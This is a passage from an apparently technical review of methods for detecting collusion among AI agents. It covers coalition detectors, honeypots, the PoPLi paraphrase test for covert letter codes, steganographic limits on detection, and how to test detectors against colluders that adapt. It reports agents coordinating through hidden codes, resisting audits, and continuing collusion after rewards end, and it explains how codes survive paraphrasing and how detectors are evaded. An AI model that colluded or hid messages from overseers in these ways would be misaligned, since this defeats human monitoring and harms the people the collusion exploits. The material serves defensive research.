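These results are less impressive than they sound, because teammates also received the same target as an input, so their hidden states would have been related before they learned anything. As a control, Berg and colleagues trained agents separately, with no contact between them, to imitate one rule per team. They then measured the agents' hidden states twice and found teams when all the agents received the same inputs, but not when each received different ones. Agents in a real conversation mostly read the same messages, and an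 overseer watching them can't give each one different inputs.

For the language-model test, Berg and colleagues used one small model instead of separate agents. They gave it descriptions of four people in two teams and treated its hidden states at the four names as the agents. The method recovered the teams in every run, but it followed the team labels even when the text described people working across teams. An overseer using it could therefore miss an unofficial coalition that differs from the agents' official teams.

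### What two agents share and others don't

J-PACT starts from a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into a short weighted list of words it is disposed to say. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the share of agent $i$'s list that belongs to concept $c$, and let $g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}}$ measure how strongly agents $i$ and $j$ share it. Among $N$ agents, the contrast for a pair is

$$r_{ij,c} = \Bigl[g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k\ne i,j}(g_{ik,c}+g_{jk,c})\Bigr]_+$$

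where the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. Subtracting what the pair shares with everyone else removes concepts that come from the common task. J-PACT averages the contrast over layers, turns and concepts, and the highest-scoring pair gives the score for the whole run.

Averaged over four models, J-PACT reached an AUROC of 0.921 on Core, 0.519 on Transfer and 0.991 on Stego. Supervised probes reached 0.993, 0.729 and 0.999 on the same environments. J-PACT does well for a method that needs no labelled collusion, except on Transfer, where it was close to chance. The agents there have different roles, so an honest pair with related jobs can share concepts that others lack, and J-PACT observes each agent only once. More rounds helped in the other two environments. On Core, AUROC rose from 0.78 with one round to 0.92 with three, and on Stego it rose from 0.88 with one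 to 0.99 with seven. Those gains come from averaging, and the method has no rule for stopping early that controls false alarms.

When J-PACT detected collusion on Core, it split the four agents into the correct two pairs 99% of the time, compared with 33% for a random split.

Larger coalitions weaken the contrast. If $m$ colluders all hold a concept equally and nobody else does, the contrast for two of them is proportional to

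$$1-\frac{m-2}{N-2}$$

This is 1 for a pair, 1/2 when three of four agents collude, and 0 when all agents do. The paper leaves coalitions of more than two agents to future work.

### Support, suspicion and honeypots

In GroupGuard, a language model labels each message as support, questioning or information, and the system draws the corresponding links. It then looks for clusters of agents that support one another. For one type of attack, false consensus, a cluster $C$ gets the score

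$$S(C) = \alpha \cdot \text{loyalty}(C) + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{aggression}(C)$$

Loyalty is the average strength of support between members, and aggression is the average strength of their criticism of outsiders. Here $\alpha$ is a weight rather than a false-alarm rate, and it is set to 0.5. Other scores are used to find agents that gang up on one target or reject all outsiders.

GroupGuard then sends the agents in a suspicious cluster honeypots, questions designed to tempt colluders into revealing themselves. One describes a colleague who criticises the agent's schedule in a group chat, with answers ranging from thanking the colleague to gathering allies for a joint rebuttal. Tao and colleagues chose the questions that best separated malicious from honest agents in simulations where they knew which agents were malicious. GroupGuard blocks the outgoing messages of any agent that fails this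 test.

In the main tests, two of five agents were attackers. GroupGuard's average accuracy ranged from 71% to 88% across models and attacks, always within two and a half percentage points of G-Safeguard, the detector trained on labelled attacks. Honeypots raised accuracy against false consensus from 63% to 83%. On general-knowledge questions, precision (the share of accusations that were correct) against false consensus was 78% and recall was 89%. At those rates, GroupGuard would cut off about one honest agent in six in these groups. The share of wrong accusations would be far higher where collusion is rare.

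The attack prompt told colluders to endorse each other's statements immediately and to marginalise dissenters together. GroupGuard's first stage measures these same habits, so the experiment mostly tests whether it can recognise behaviour that Tao and colleagues had specified for both the colluders and the detector. A honeypot doesn't depend on links between agents, so it might expose a member of a coalition that leaves none, but GroupGuard sends honeypots only to agents already flagged as suspicious from the network. Sending some to randomly chosen agents would partly remove that limitation.

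### Dense groups among honest experts

At large conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. AAAI, which runs a major AI conference, reported evidence in July 2026 that reviewers had coordinated their bids to be assigned one another's papers. Zhou and colleagues simulated a conference with 100 papers and 140 language-model reviewers, 92 of whom were also authors. They formed rings of two or three authors with overlapping expertise and told each member to place the strongest possible bid on its partners' papers.

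Colluders got 62% to 64% of the reviews they sought, compared with 18% to 23% when the same reviewers behaved honestly. They also scored their partners' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest co-reviewers did.

Zhou and colleagues then gave several detectors the bids and the authors' names. One detector draws an arrow from each reviewer to every author whose paper that reviewer wants to review, repeatedly deletes the reviewer with the fewest arrows, and keeps the densest group it finds. It caught 16 of the 18 colluders, who formed eight rings, but it flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers to do so. A random choice of 89 would have included about 11 colluders. In a separate simulation where everyone was honest, the method flagged 17 of the same 18 people. It was finding researchers with similar interests, who want to read each other's papers.

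Another detector, TellTail, looks for groups with more mutual bids than their members' general activity would explain. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the strongest bids, TellTail flagged about four reviewers on average. About three of them were colluders, so it missed about 15 of the 18 colluders, even though the researchers chose that filter knowing that colluders used the strongest bids. TellTail returns only one group, so it can't cover eight separate rings. An auditor could remove each group found and search again, but every further search adds to the false alarms. These figures come from a single set of simulated conferences, so they don't show how much the results would vary.

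TellTail keeps only mutual links, so a one-way ring of favours would not appear in its network. The simulated rings didn't test this because their members bid on each other's papers in both directions. AAAI responded to the suspected collusion by restricting assignments in which two reviewers handle each other's papers. A one-way ring of three would satisfy that restriction, and AAAI would have to find it through the audits it has planned for the remaining cases.

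## When can collusion be told apart from honest coordination?

A search for coalitions finds agents whose behaviour is linked, but the behaviour of honest agents is often linked too. The reviewers in the conference simulation wanted to read each other's papers because they worked on similar subjects. Statisticians call such a shared influence a common cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that a common cause can make two agents' decisions correlate without any communication, so correlation alone doesn't show that they are working together.

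Sellers may be colluding even if their prices show no statistical dependence. For example, two sellers that both charge 1.92 every day have a total correlation of zero, because neither price ever varies.

### Why honest agents move together

Two agents' decisions can be correlated simply because both do the same job well. Suppose half of all cases deserve a yes, and two reviewers each judge 90% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases, whereas two reviewers tossing coins would agree on 50%. Over 100 cases, a test for independence would almost certainly flag them.

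An auditor can exclude cases where models agree because they are both right by looking only at mistakes, but models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than 33% of the time.

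Models that shared a developer or a base architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A teacher who saw this in two exam papers would suspect copying, but Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Models also receive the same news. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Overlapping training data is one suggested cause, but part of the correlation arises because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two models that always forecast 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

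Correlated decisions can hurt people even without collusion. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuited to the job. The firms have good reason to fix this, but there is no coalition to break up. If one firm changed its ranking, the others would keep theirs.

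### Choosing an honest benchmark

The simplest test is whether agents act independently, but it leads to false accusations whenever a common cause influences honest agents. Subtracting the effect of public information helps only if the auditor knows what the agents knew, and strong correlations remained among the Ethereum block builders after this correction. Hespanhol and Aswani stress that rejecting their competitive benchmark is evidence of collusion but does not prove it.

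A matched honest group does the same job as the colluding group, with the same models and information. Mohsin and Rahman match the groups on size, names, speaking order, the number of agents with private instructions, and the round in which those instructions arrive. They then run colluding and honest versions of the same case. Any remaining difference between the groups can be mistaken for collusion, as shown by the agents who received the colluders' brief and refused it.

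Matching can also hide collusion if the supposedly honest group is colluding. An authority might compare one market with others that use the same pricing software. If the software has learned to keep prices high everywhere, no market will stand out.

The auditor can instead cut the link between the agents and compare their behavior before and after. This needs no second group, but a change in behavior doesn't prove collusion, because honest agents also use links to coordinate. Two warehouse robots that can no longer exchange their routes will get in each other's way. If the auditor cuts the link by replacing messages with blank ones, those may also confuse an agent that has never received one. And cutting the link may change nothing if the colluders have already settled on a price that they charge whatever happens.

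### Changing one thing and watching the response

An auditor can rule out common causes by changing what one agent sees. Suppose two sellers, A and B, both charge a high price on days with good news and a low price on other days, so their recorded prices always match. The auditor shows B a false price for A, chosen by tossing a coin. Because the coin toss is unrelated to the news, if B's price depends on the false price, B must be responding to it. If B's price doesn't depend on it, the earlier correlation came from something else.

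*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to agents that learn to bid to supply power. The tests included looking for punishment and making the agents short-sighted, so that future retaliation no longer mattered to them. In two low-demand markets, the results pointed to tacit collusion. Bids there stayed above the competitive level even after the agents became short-sighted, so part of the markup came from market power created by the grid's layout. Another market, with medium demand and large cost differences, also had high prices, but no test found signs of collusion there.

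Competitive sellers follow each other's prices, and colleagues act on each other's messages, so a response to another agent does not prove collusion. The auditor needs to change something that matters to colluders but not to honest agents. GroupGuard's honeypots are meant to do this with tempting questions, and a newer test does this by changing the wording of a message.

### One message, two readers

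Suppose sellers A and B agree that a message from A starting with S means "hold your price" and one starting with L means "lower it". Other sellers see an ordinary remark about the market. If an overseer rewords the remark so that it starts with a different letter, B loses its instruction, but an agent that reads only for meaning should behave as before.

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, turns this into a measure called PoPLi. The overseer takes a prompt that B received, replaces A's latest message with a paraphrase, and runs B's model on both versions. The overseer then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has B's role and the public history but none of B's private instructions or notes. For a listener $L$, the sensitivity to wording is

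$$\mathrm{PL}(L) = \mathbb{E}_t\,\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\pi_L(\cdot \mid z_t),\ \pi_L(\cdot \mid \Pi(z_t))\bigr)$$

Here $z_t$ is A's message at turn $t$, $\Pi(z_t)$ is its paraphrase, and $\pi_L$ gives the probabilities that the listener lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its asking price. TV is the total variation distance, used earlier to compare responses to price cuts. PoPLi is B's sensitivity minus the outsider's.

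The estimate uses only five replies to each version, so the two sets would differ somewhat by chance. Denamganaï therefore subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the original message. If B holds its price in all five replies to the original and in one of five replies to the paraphrase, the distance is 0.8. If two sets of replies to the original differ by 0.2, that turn contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

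Denamganaï predicted that PoPLi would be above zero in every market with a code, and that its 95% interval would include zero in every market without one. Because a zero would mean little if the outsider ignored A altogether, Denamganaï also predicted that the outsider would respond to the content of A's messages when A openly stated its plans.

The tests used a short version of Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, with three sellers, three buyers and ten trading hours. All six traders were copies of one DeepSeek model, but A's messages came from a script. Each of five conditions had ten markets, and Denamganaï replayed 40 hours from each condition. The fifth condition combined the code with a stated plan, which matched the code in some hours and contradicted it in others. For comparison, another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the messages and judged whether each market contained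 collusion.

| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated plan | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
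| Code and stated plan: matching hours | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated plan: contradictory hours | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | Same markets | Same markets |

PoPLi separated the markets with a code from those without one, and the difference came from B. In the first run with the code, B's sensitivity to wording was 0.615, compared with 0.000 for the outsider. The predictions for openly stated plans held, but only narrowly. The interval for PoPLi ended at zero, and the outsider's response to A's content was 0.052, with an interval starting at 0.003.

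The outsider was also an imperfect stand-in for B. It raised its price in 89% of its replies to unchanged messages, so it had little room to react to wording. But comparing each reply with the listener's own usual price, instead of B's previous price, gave similar results.

The monitor that read only A's messages could not have recognised the code, because A's remarks came from the same script, with randomly chosen first letters, whether or not B knew what the letters meant. The monitor that read every seller's messages did worse than guessing. It flagged nine of the ten markets without an instruction to collude, but only six of the ten with the code alone.

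Denamganaï counts those nine as false alarms, but the sellers in these markets talked openly about price floors without being told to. That could count as emergent collusion under a broad definition, so the monitor may have been right. If so, the "no collusion" condition includes collusion and is a flawed test of the monitor, though it is still a fair test of whether PoPLi reacts when there is no code.

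### What PoPLi leaves out

PoPLi detects a private channel, but collusion doesn't always need one. The sellers with a joint reward and neutral messages, for example, scored zero. PoPLi can also miss a code that depends on what a message says. If A mentions demand to mean "hold" and costs to mean "lower", a faithful paraphrase preserves the signal. The test changes only the latest message, so it would also miss a convention carried by earlier ones.

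If copies of a model learn a code in training, the code may be stored in their shared weights. An outsider with the same weights would then understand it as well as B does, and PoPLi would fall towards zero. Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider from another provider, but hasn't tested one. These experiments used a code that the researcher supplied, so they don't show how PoPLi would perform on one that agents invented.

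Honest agents may also have private codes. Two colleagues who use their own abbreviations would react to a rewording that seems insignificant to an outsider. No condition included such a pair, and Denamganaï leaves harmless shorthand to future work. A high score is therefore a reason to find out what the code is for, but it doesn't establish collusion.

Reading the agents' private notes is often an easier way to discover the code. B's notes mentioned it in all 40 sampled hours, and an overseer must already have access to the notes to remove them from the outsider's prompt. PoPLi is more useful when the notes are too numerous to read or don't reveal the code, because the overseer can remove them without understanding them.

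### How much the messages can reveal

A code usually changes the messages at least slightly. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of honest messages and $p_1$ that of colluding ones. Their relative entropy is

$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_x p_1(x)\,\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the colluding message distribution from the honest one is the average amount that one colluding message adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the previous section. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

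Any test raises an alarm on some set of possible records, $S$. Its recall is $P_1(S)$ and its false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is $P_0(S)$, where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of whole records. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions can give to any set, so recall can't exceed $\alpha$ by more than that distance. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance in turn:

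$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)}$$

Relative entropy adds up over independent messages. If each contributes $\varepsilon$, a record of $n$ messages has a relative entropy of $n\varepsilon$, and therefore

$$\text{recall} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{n\varepsilon}{2}}$$

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) applies the same steps to an eavesdropper trying to detect a weak radio signal in noise.

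To see how small 0.001 nats is, suppose honest sellers start 50% of their messages with S and colluders start 52.2% with S. The table gives the limit on recall at a 1% false alarm rate, and the approximate recall of the best test in this example, which counts the messages that start with S.

| Messages | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Best test in the letter example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 3% |
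| 1,000 | 72% | 18% |
| 10,000 | None | 98% |

With 100 messages, even an auditor who knows exactly how the colluders write can catch at most about 23% of them. This upper bound no longer limits the detector at about 2,000 messages. Detection still isn't guaranteed, because an auditor who doesn't know which feature to count must search for it, with the difficulties described in the previous section.

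The limit on telling collusion apart from honest coordination depends on which records the auditor examines. For the even-number coalition, a bound calculated from two bidders' records does not limit what a test of all three can detect.

Colluders can also weaken their signal as the record grows. Bash and colleagues prove that, over their noisy channel, the amount of information a sender can reliably hide grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions. Under this square-root law, four times as many transmissions allow about twice as much hidden information. A sender who tries to hide more either gets caught or sends messages the partner can't read.

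No such law helps the overseer if the difference is exactly zero. Cachin (1998) proposed zero difference as a standard for steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call this perfect security, because every statistical test then has a recall equal to its false-alarm rate, however long the record. They prove that, in their model, a sender and receiver who share a secret key can meet this standard while hiding a steady amount of information per symbol.

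A difference that merely shrinks towards zero doesn't offer the same protection. Wang and Moulin criticise Cachin's weaker definition, which requires only that the relative entropy per symbol tends to zero. If the per-symbol value falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total over $n$ symbols still grows as $\sqrt{n}$ and can eventually expose the sender.

Perfect security requires messages that match the honest distribution exactly, which is hard for learners guided only by reward. These results show what colluders could achieve, but not that training leads agents to do so.

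### When the messages reveal nothing

Even perfectly hidden messages can cause harm only by affecting what somebody does. In the markets with both a code and a stated plan, B lowered its price 52 percentage points more often after an L than after an S. An auditor who compared the letters with B's prices could have seen the pattern, although the letters alone revealed nothing. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, cautions that monitoring the effects of messages helps only if those effects become visible in time to prevent the harm. An overseer might stop a price-fixing scheme after a week but couldn't recall a leaked medical record.

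The overseer can also make collusion less rewarding without knowing who is colluding. If it controls the rewards, the obvious step is to remove any joint reward. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model sellers deviated from the competitive benchmark by 22%, and giving them unequal access to data reduced this to 7%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented sustained coordination. Lee's mixtures of models from different companies did not do so reliably, so differences in how the agents learn may matter more than which companies made them. Adding competitors was less dependable, because three sellers took longer to coordinate than two but could reach even higher prices.

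Controlling the channels can destroy some codes. Paraphrasing every message would have disrupted the letter code, since Denamganaï's paraphrases changed the first letter in 236 of 240 cases. But codes based on meaning would survive. Denamganaï cites experiments by Mathew and colleagues in which one-bit codes, optimised against paraphrasing, got through more than 90% of the time.

Narrowing a channel may not reduce the harm much either. Schroeder de Witt argues that strategic agents will use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging information they can. A single bit is enough to signal whether a borrower is likely to default, or whether to hold or lower a price. The overseer could pose as a colluder to test whether a channel exists, but agents that authenticate their messages can recognise the impostor.

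Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit the harm that agents can do even if they communicate. A cap on how much the agents can trade or spend in a day, for instance, works whether or not anyone can decode their messages.

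## How should a detector be tested against colluders that learn?

Image recognition researchers have faced a version of this problem with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Many published defences seemed to stop such attacks, but had stopped only the ones their designers tried.

### Defences that held until someone studied them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed to protect a classifier even from an attacker who knew how it worked. Seven of the defences owed their good results to the same flaw. Attackers usually search for adversarial examples by following the gradient, which indicates what small changes to an image will mislead the classifier most. These seven defences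 made the gradient useless, so the usual search failed, but the misleading images still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks that defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the other two defences, which trains the classifier on attacked images, worked as well as its designers had claimed.

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Almost no new defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests, and defeated every one at least in part. The designers had often reused attacks built to beat earlier defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated, because each defence needs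 its own analysis. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate what share of all defences would fail.

For language models, too, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that none of twelve defences against forbidden requests and planted instructions withstood strong adaptive attacks.

Google DeepMind found the same problem in tests of its own model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts, built to beat Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. But when the testers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best method succeeded 94.6% of the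 time in a calendar task, compared with 100% against the older model.

The 18% and 94.6% figures come from different tasks, so the adaptation doesn't explain the whole difference. Not every defence failed. A warning added to the prompt limited the same attack method to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0.

These cases show how far a fixed test can overstate how well a defence works, but they don't show that collusion detectors will do as badly. An attacker who alters an image only has to fool a classifier, whereas colluders have to fool a detector while also coordinating and making a profit. A pricing learner trained without a detector can't have adapted to one, but it may still escape detection because its collusion differs from the examples the detector learned from. A detector therefore needs testing first on colluders that learned from reward alone, and then on colluders that could also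 learn from the detector.

### A reward that names no strategy

The tester first needs a reward that agents can increase by colluding, without giving them any text that explains how. Profit in the two-price market described earlier works, because a seller gains from charging the high price only if the other seller charges it too.

*PROVE* (2026) describes another reward with this effect, in a game where language-model agents accept or reject a peer's work. The rules require evidence, but the reward depends only on whether the verdict turns out to be right. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further $\lambda$. If the peer's work is right with probability $p$, an agent that never checks it expects

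$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)-p$$

Accepting pays more whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{2(2p-1)}{1-p}$$

At a success rate of $p = 0.87$, blind acceptance is advantageous unless the penalty exceeds 11.4. *PROVE* gives a threshold of about 11 at the same rate, so its scoring is probably similar. At $p = 0.95$ the threshold is 36, so better agents have more reason to skip the check. According to *PROVE*, agents that receive this feedback drift toward accepting work without evidence.

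In this simplified version, however, an agent gains by accepting unchecked work whatever its partner does, so two agents that both accept it may be taking the same shortcut independently. A test of a coalition detector should reward misconduct only when others join in, as with the high price.

The tester also has to search the prompts, the training examples and the instructions to any grading model for descriptions of collusion, since a single one would make the colluders scripted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends preparing a written threat model. For a collusion detector, it would list what the colluders want, what they know about the detector and what they can do. Without that list, a designer can dismiss any failure as something the detector was never meant to catch.

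### How many runs are enough

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may produce different coalitions, or one may produce none. A thousand conversations from one trained team all show the same coalition, so the test's sample size is the number of separately trained teams.

If a type of coalition forms in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

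If a type of collusion forms in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Likewise, if a detector raises no alarm in 300 independent honest cases, the tester can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

| What the tester wants | Independent runs or cases needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing a coalition type that forms in 5% of runs | 59 |
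| The same for a type that forms in 1% of runs | 299 |
| A 95% chance of at least ten examples of the 5% type | About 310 |
| 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, given no alarms | About 300 |
| 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, given no alarms | About 3,000 |

Few experiments with language models are large enough to reliably reveal rare forms of collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which studies agents that began to collude because of a reward, used 15 histories per model. A form of collusion that arises in 5% of histories would be absent from 46% of samples of that size.

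One coalition is also far too few to measure a detector's recall. If a detector catches nine of ten coalitions, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 56% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval is 82% to 95%.

Honest cases from the same team resemble one another too. Suppose the 300 honest cases are 30 conversations from each of ten teams, and that alarm outcomes for two conversations from the same team have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the sample by $1 + 29 \times 0.2 = 6.8$, which leaves the equivalent of about 44 independent cases. If none of the 300 raised an alarm, the test would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 7%. The cases used to set the alarm threshold can't count toward this total, because the tester chose the threshold to suit them.

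### Deciding which runs contain a coalition

The tester knows which agents are colluding when the colluders are scripted, but has to infer it from outcomes when the agents learn. Suitable evidence includes prices above an honest benchmark, or the measures of regret and coalition advantage described earlier. Harm to outsiders alone isn't enough, because agents acting independently can also cause it.

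To check whether the agents depend on each other, the tester can rerun a team with one member replaced by an agent known to be honest. A fresh copy of the same model is a poor replacement because it may collude too. If the other agents' gains disappear, the replaced member was probably part of the coalition. Repeating this for each agent gives a list of probable members. The test may miss a coalition that can lose any one member with no effect on its gains, so the tester may need to replace some agents in pairs.

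People who assign these labels shouldn't see the detector's scores, and they should write down their criteria before the runs begin. The criteria shouldn't rely on the same evidence the detector uses. If a detector looks for matching bids and the labellers define a coalition as agents whose bids match, the detector is guaranteed high recall.

Some cases will remain unclear, and leaving them out can make the detector look better than it is. Suppose 100 runs contain 40 clear coalitions, 40 clearly honest teams and 20 uncertain ones. The detector flags 36 of the clear coalitions and five of the uncertain teams. Recall is 90% if the tester drops the uncertain runs, but 68% if all of them contain coalitions. If none does, the five flags are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate among the 60 honest teams is at least 8%. A test report should give all of these figures. If the range is too wide to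 be useful, the tester needs better evidence about the uncertain runs, because changing the detector won't narrow it.

### Scoring with a frozen detector

Before seeing any test scores, the tester freezes the detector's weights, its alarm threshold and its rule for combining the agents' scores. On NARCBench, five combining rules all scored perfectly in the training environment but ranked differently in other environments. If a tester tried all five on the test runs and reported only the best score, that score would be partly due to luck.

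The detector should score each case before the outcome is known. In a committee, this means before the vote, because the votes can reveal whether the agents colluded. A market has no comparable moment, because the high prices that are evidence of collusion are also the harm it does. The tester can instead report how many rounds customers paid high prices before the detector raised an alarm. The detector must not be given what the labellers learned by replacing agents or forcing price cuts, unless an overseer could do the same in practice.

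A detector's recall on familiar colluders is weak evidence of its recall on new ones, so the tester holds some learning algorithms, group sizes and environments out of its training. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence tested only on the attacks it trained on will probably look stronger than it is. A detector developed on pairs of Q-learners in a market might be tested on a different algorithm in the same market, then on five Q-learners, then on pairs of Q-learners in an auction, and finally on all three changes at once. Making one change at a time shows which of them reduces recall.

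Testing in only one environment can mislead, because two detectors may rank differently in another. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, J-PACT clearly beat an alternative score on NARCBench's Core environment (0.921 against 0.745), but the alternative was ahead on Transfer (0.652 against 0.519), although the margins of error overlapped.

The choice of honest teams matters as much as the choice of colluders. If every colluding team went through reward training and no honest team did, a detector could succeed by detecting the effects of training rather than collusion. The table lists the groups that would separate these two explanations, all on the same task and with the same underlying model.

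| Group | Reward | Prompt | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed colluders | No training on this task | Tells them to collude | Recall on scripted collusion |
| Learned colluders | Joint misconduct raises it | Ordinary | Recall on emergent collusion |
| Learners that formed no coalition | Same as the learned colluders | Ordinary | Whether the detector reacts to the training |
| Honest learners | Honest teamwork raises it | Ordinary | Whether the detector reacts to teamwork |
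| Adaptive colluders | Misconduct raises it, alarms lower it | Ordinary | How recall changes under pressure |

This test compares recall on the instructed and the learned colluders, which the studies described earlier did not do. Rose and colleagues call for testing on both kinds of collusion, but their examples of each came from different tasks.

*Sticky Collusion* shows that switching off the reward for a team that already colludes can fail to produce honest agents. Collusion stayed close to its earlier level after the reward stopped, and some agents noted in their private reasoning that the reward had ended but carried on. When the researchers also deleted the reward from the system prompt, the collusion rate of one model, GPT-6-Luna, was still 59%. The agents' memory of earlier rounds seems to have sustained the collusion, so honest teams need their own history from the start.

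### Letting the colluders adapt

So far, the colluders have had no reason to avoid the detector. In the next stage, an alarm costs them something. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s ordinary reward and $A$ is 1 when the detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, the agent now learns from

$$r_i' = r_i - cA$$

The number $c$ sets the penalty for being caught. When $c$ is zero, the agents are the learned colluders from the previous stage. The tester trains new teams at several values of $c$ and checks whether each one still contains a coalition. Some teams may stop colluding, which is a success for the overseer even though it lowers the number of colluders caught.

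Models may respond to pressure very differently. In *Sticky Collusion*, an audit message that named the violation reduced collusion to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. Gemini's collusion fell in just three of its 15 histories, too few to rule out chance. The message was a warning, not a detector that models could train against, but these differences are a good reason to test a detector against more than one model.

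Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the opponent knows how a defence works, because methods rarely stay secret. A defender may keep small secrets if they are easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. For a collusion detector, a fresh random choice of which conversations to audit would qualify, but an unpublished scoring rule would not.

If recall stays high, the detector may be good or the colluders' training may have failed. Several of Carlini and colleagues' checks for image defences can be adapted to tell these apart. The colluders should beat a detector that the tester has deliberately weakened. More training against the detector shouldn't make them easier to catch, and doubling the training shouldn't change the final result much. If any of these checks fails, the tester has learned little about the detector's strength.

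It also helps to keep the unadapted colluders in the final comparison. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested three attack methods against eight defences, and in eight of the 24 combinations the attacks designed for the defence did worse than those designed without it. They suspect that the defences made the search for attacks harder without making the model safer. The same could happen with colluders whose only feedback is an occasional alarm.

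Random testing can't replace testing against colluders that learn. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. Learners that profit from such a failure may find it much sooner.

### Reporting the decline as a curve

A single score taken before the colluders adapt doesn't show how long it will last. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes reporting a curve. (Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages.) The colluders revise their code over several rounds while keeping a minimum flow of information, and the tester records the detector's AUROC after each round. Two numbers summarise the curve. One is its average over $R$ rounds:

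$$\mathrm{AUCC} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathrm{AUC}_r$$

The other is the adaptation half-life, the round at which the AUROC has fallen halfway from its starting value to 0.5.

For example, suppose a detector starts at 0.95 and then scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. Its average over those four rounds is 0.76, and it falls below the halfway point of 0.725 in the third. A detector that fell to 0.76 in the first round and stayed there would have the same average but no half-life within the test. An overseer would probably prefer the second detector, because the first is still getting worse. The average also depends on how many rounds the tester chooses, so the report should include the whole curve.

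The proposal is sensible, but the paper contains no experimental evidence for it. Ghanem labels every number in the results tables an illustrative placeholder, including the decline under adaptation that the paper presents as its core result. According to a note in the paper, measured results must replace the placeholders before submission, yet the manuscript has a submission date of 5 August 2026. Some of the analysis discusses the expected pattern in such detail that a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a finding. The paper does contain a test plan and an argument from known mathematics, including the relative-entropy limit explained earlier.

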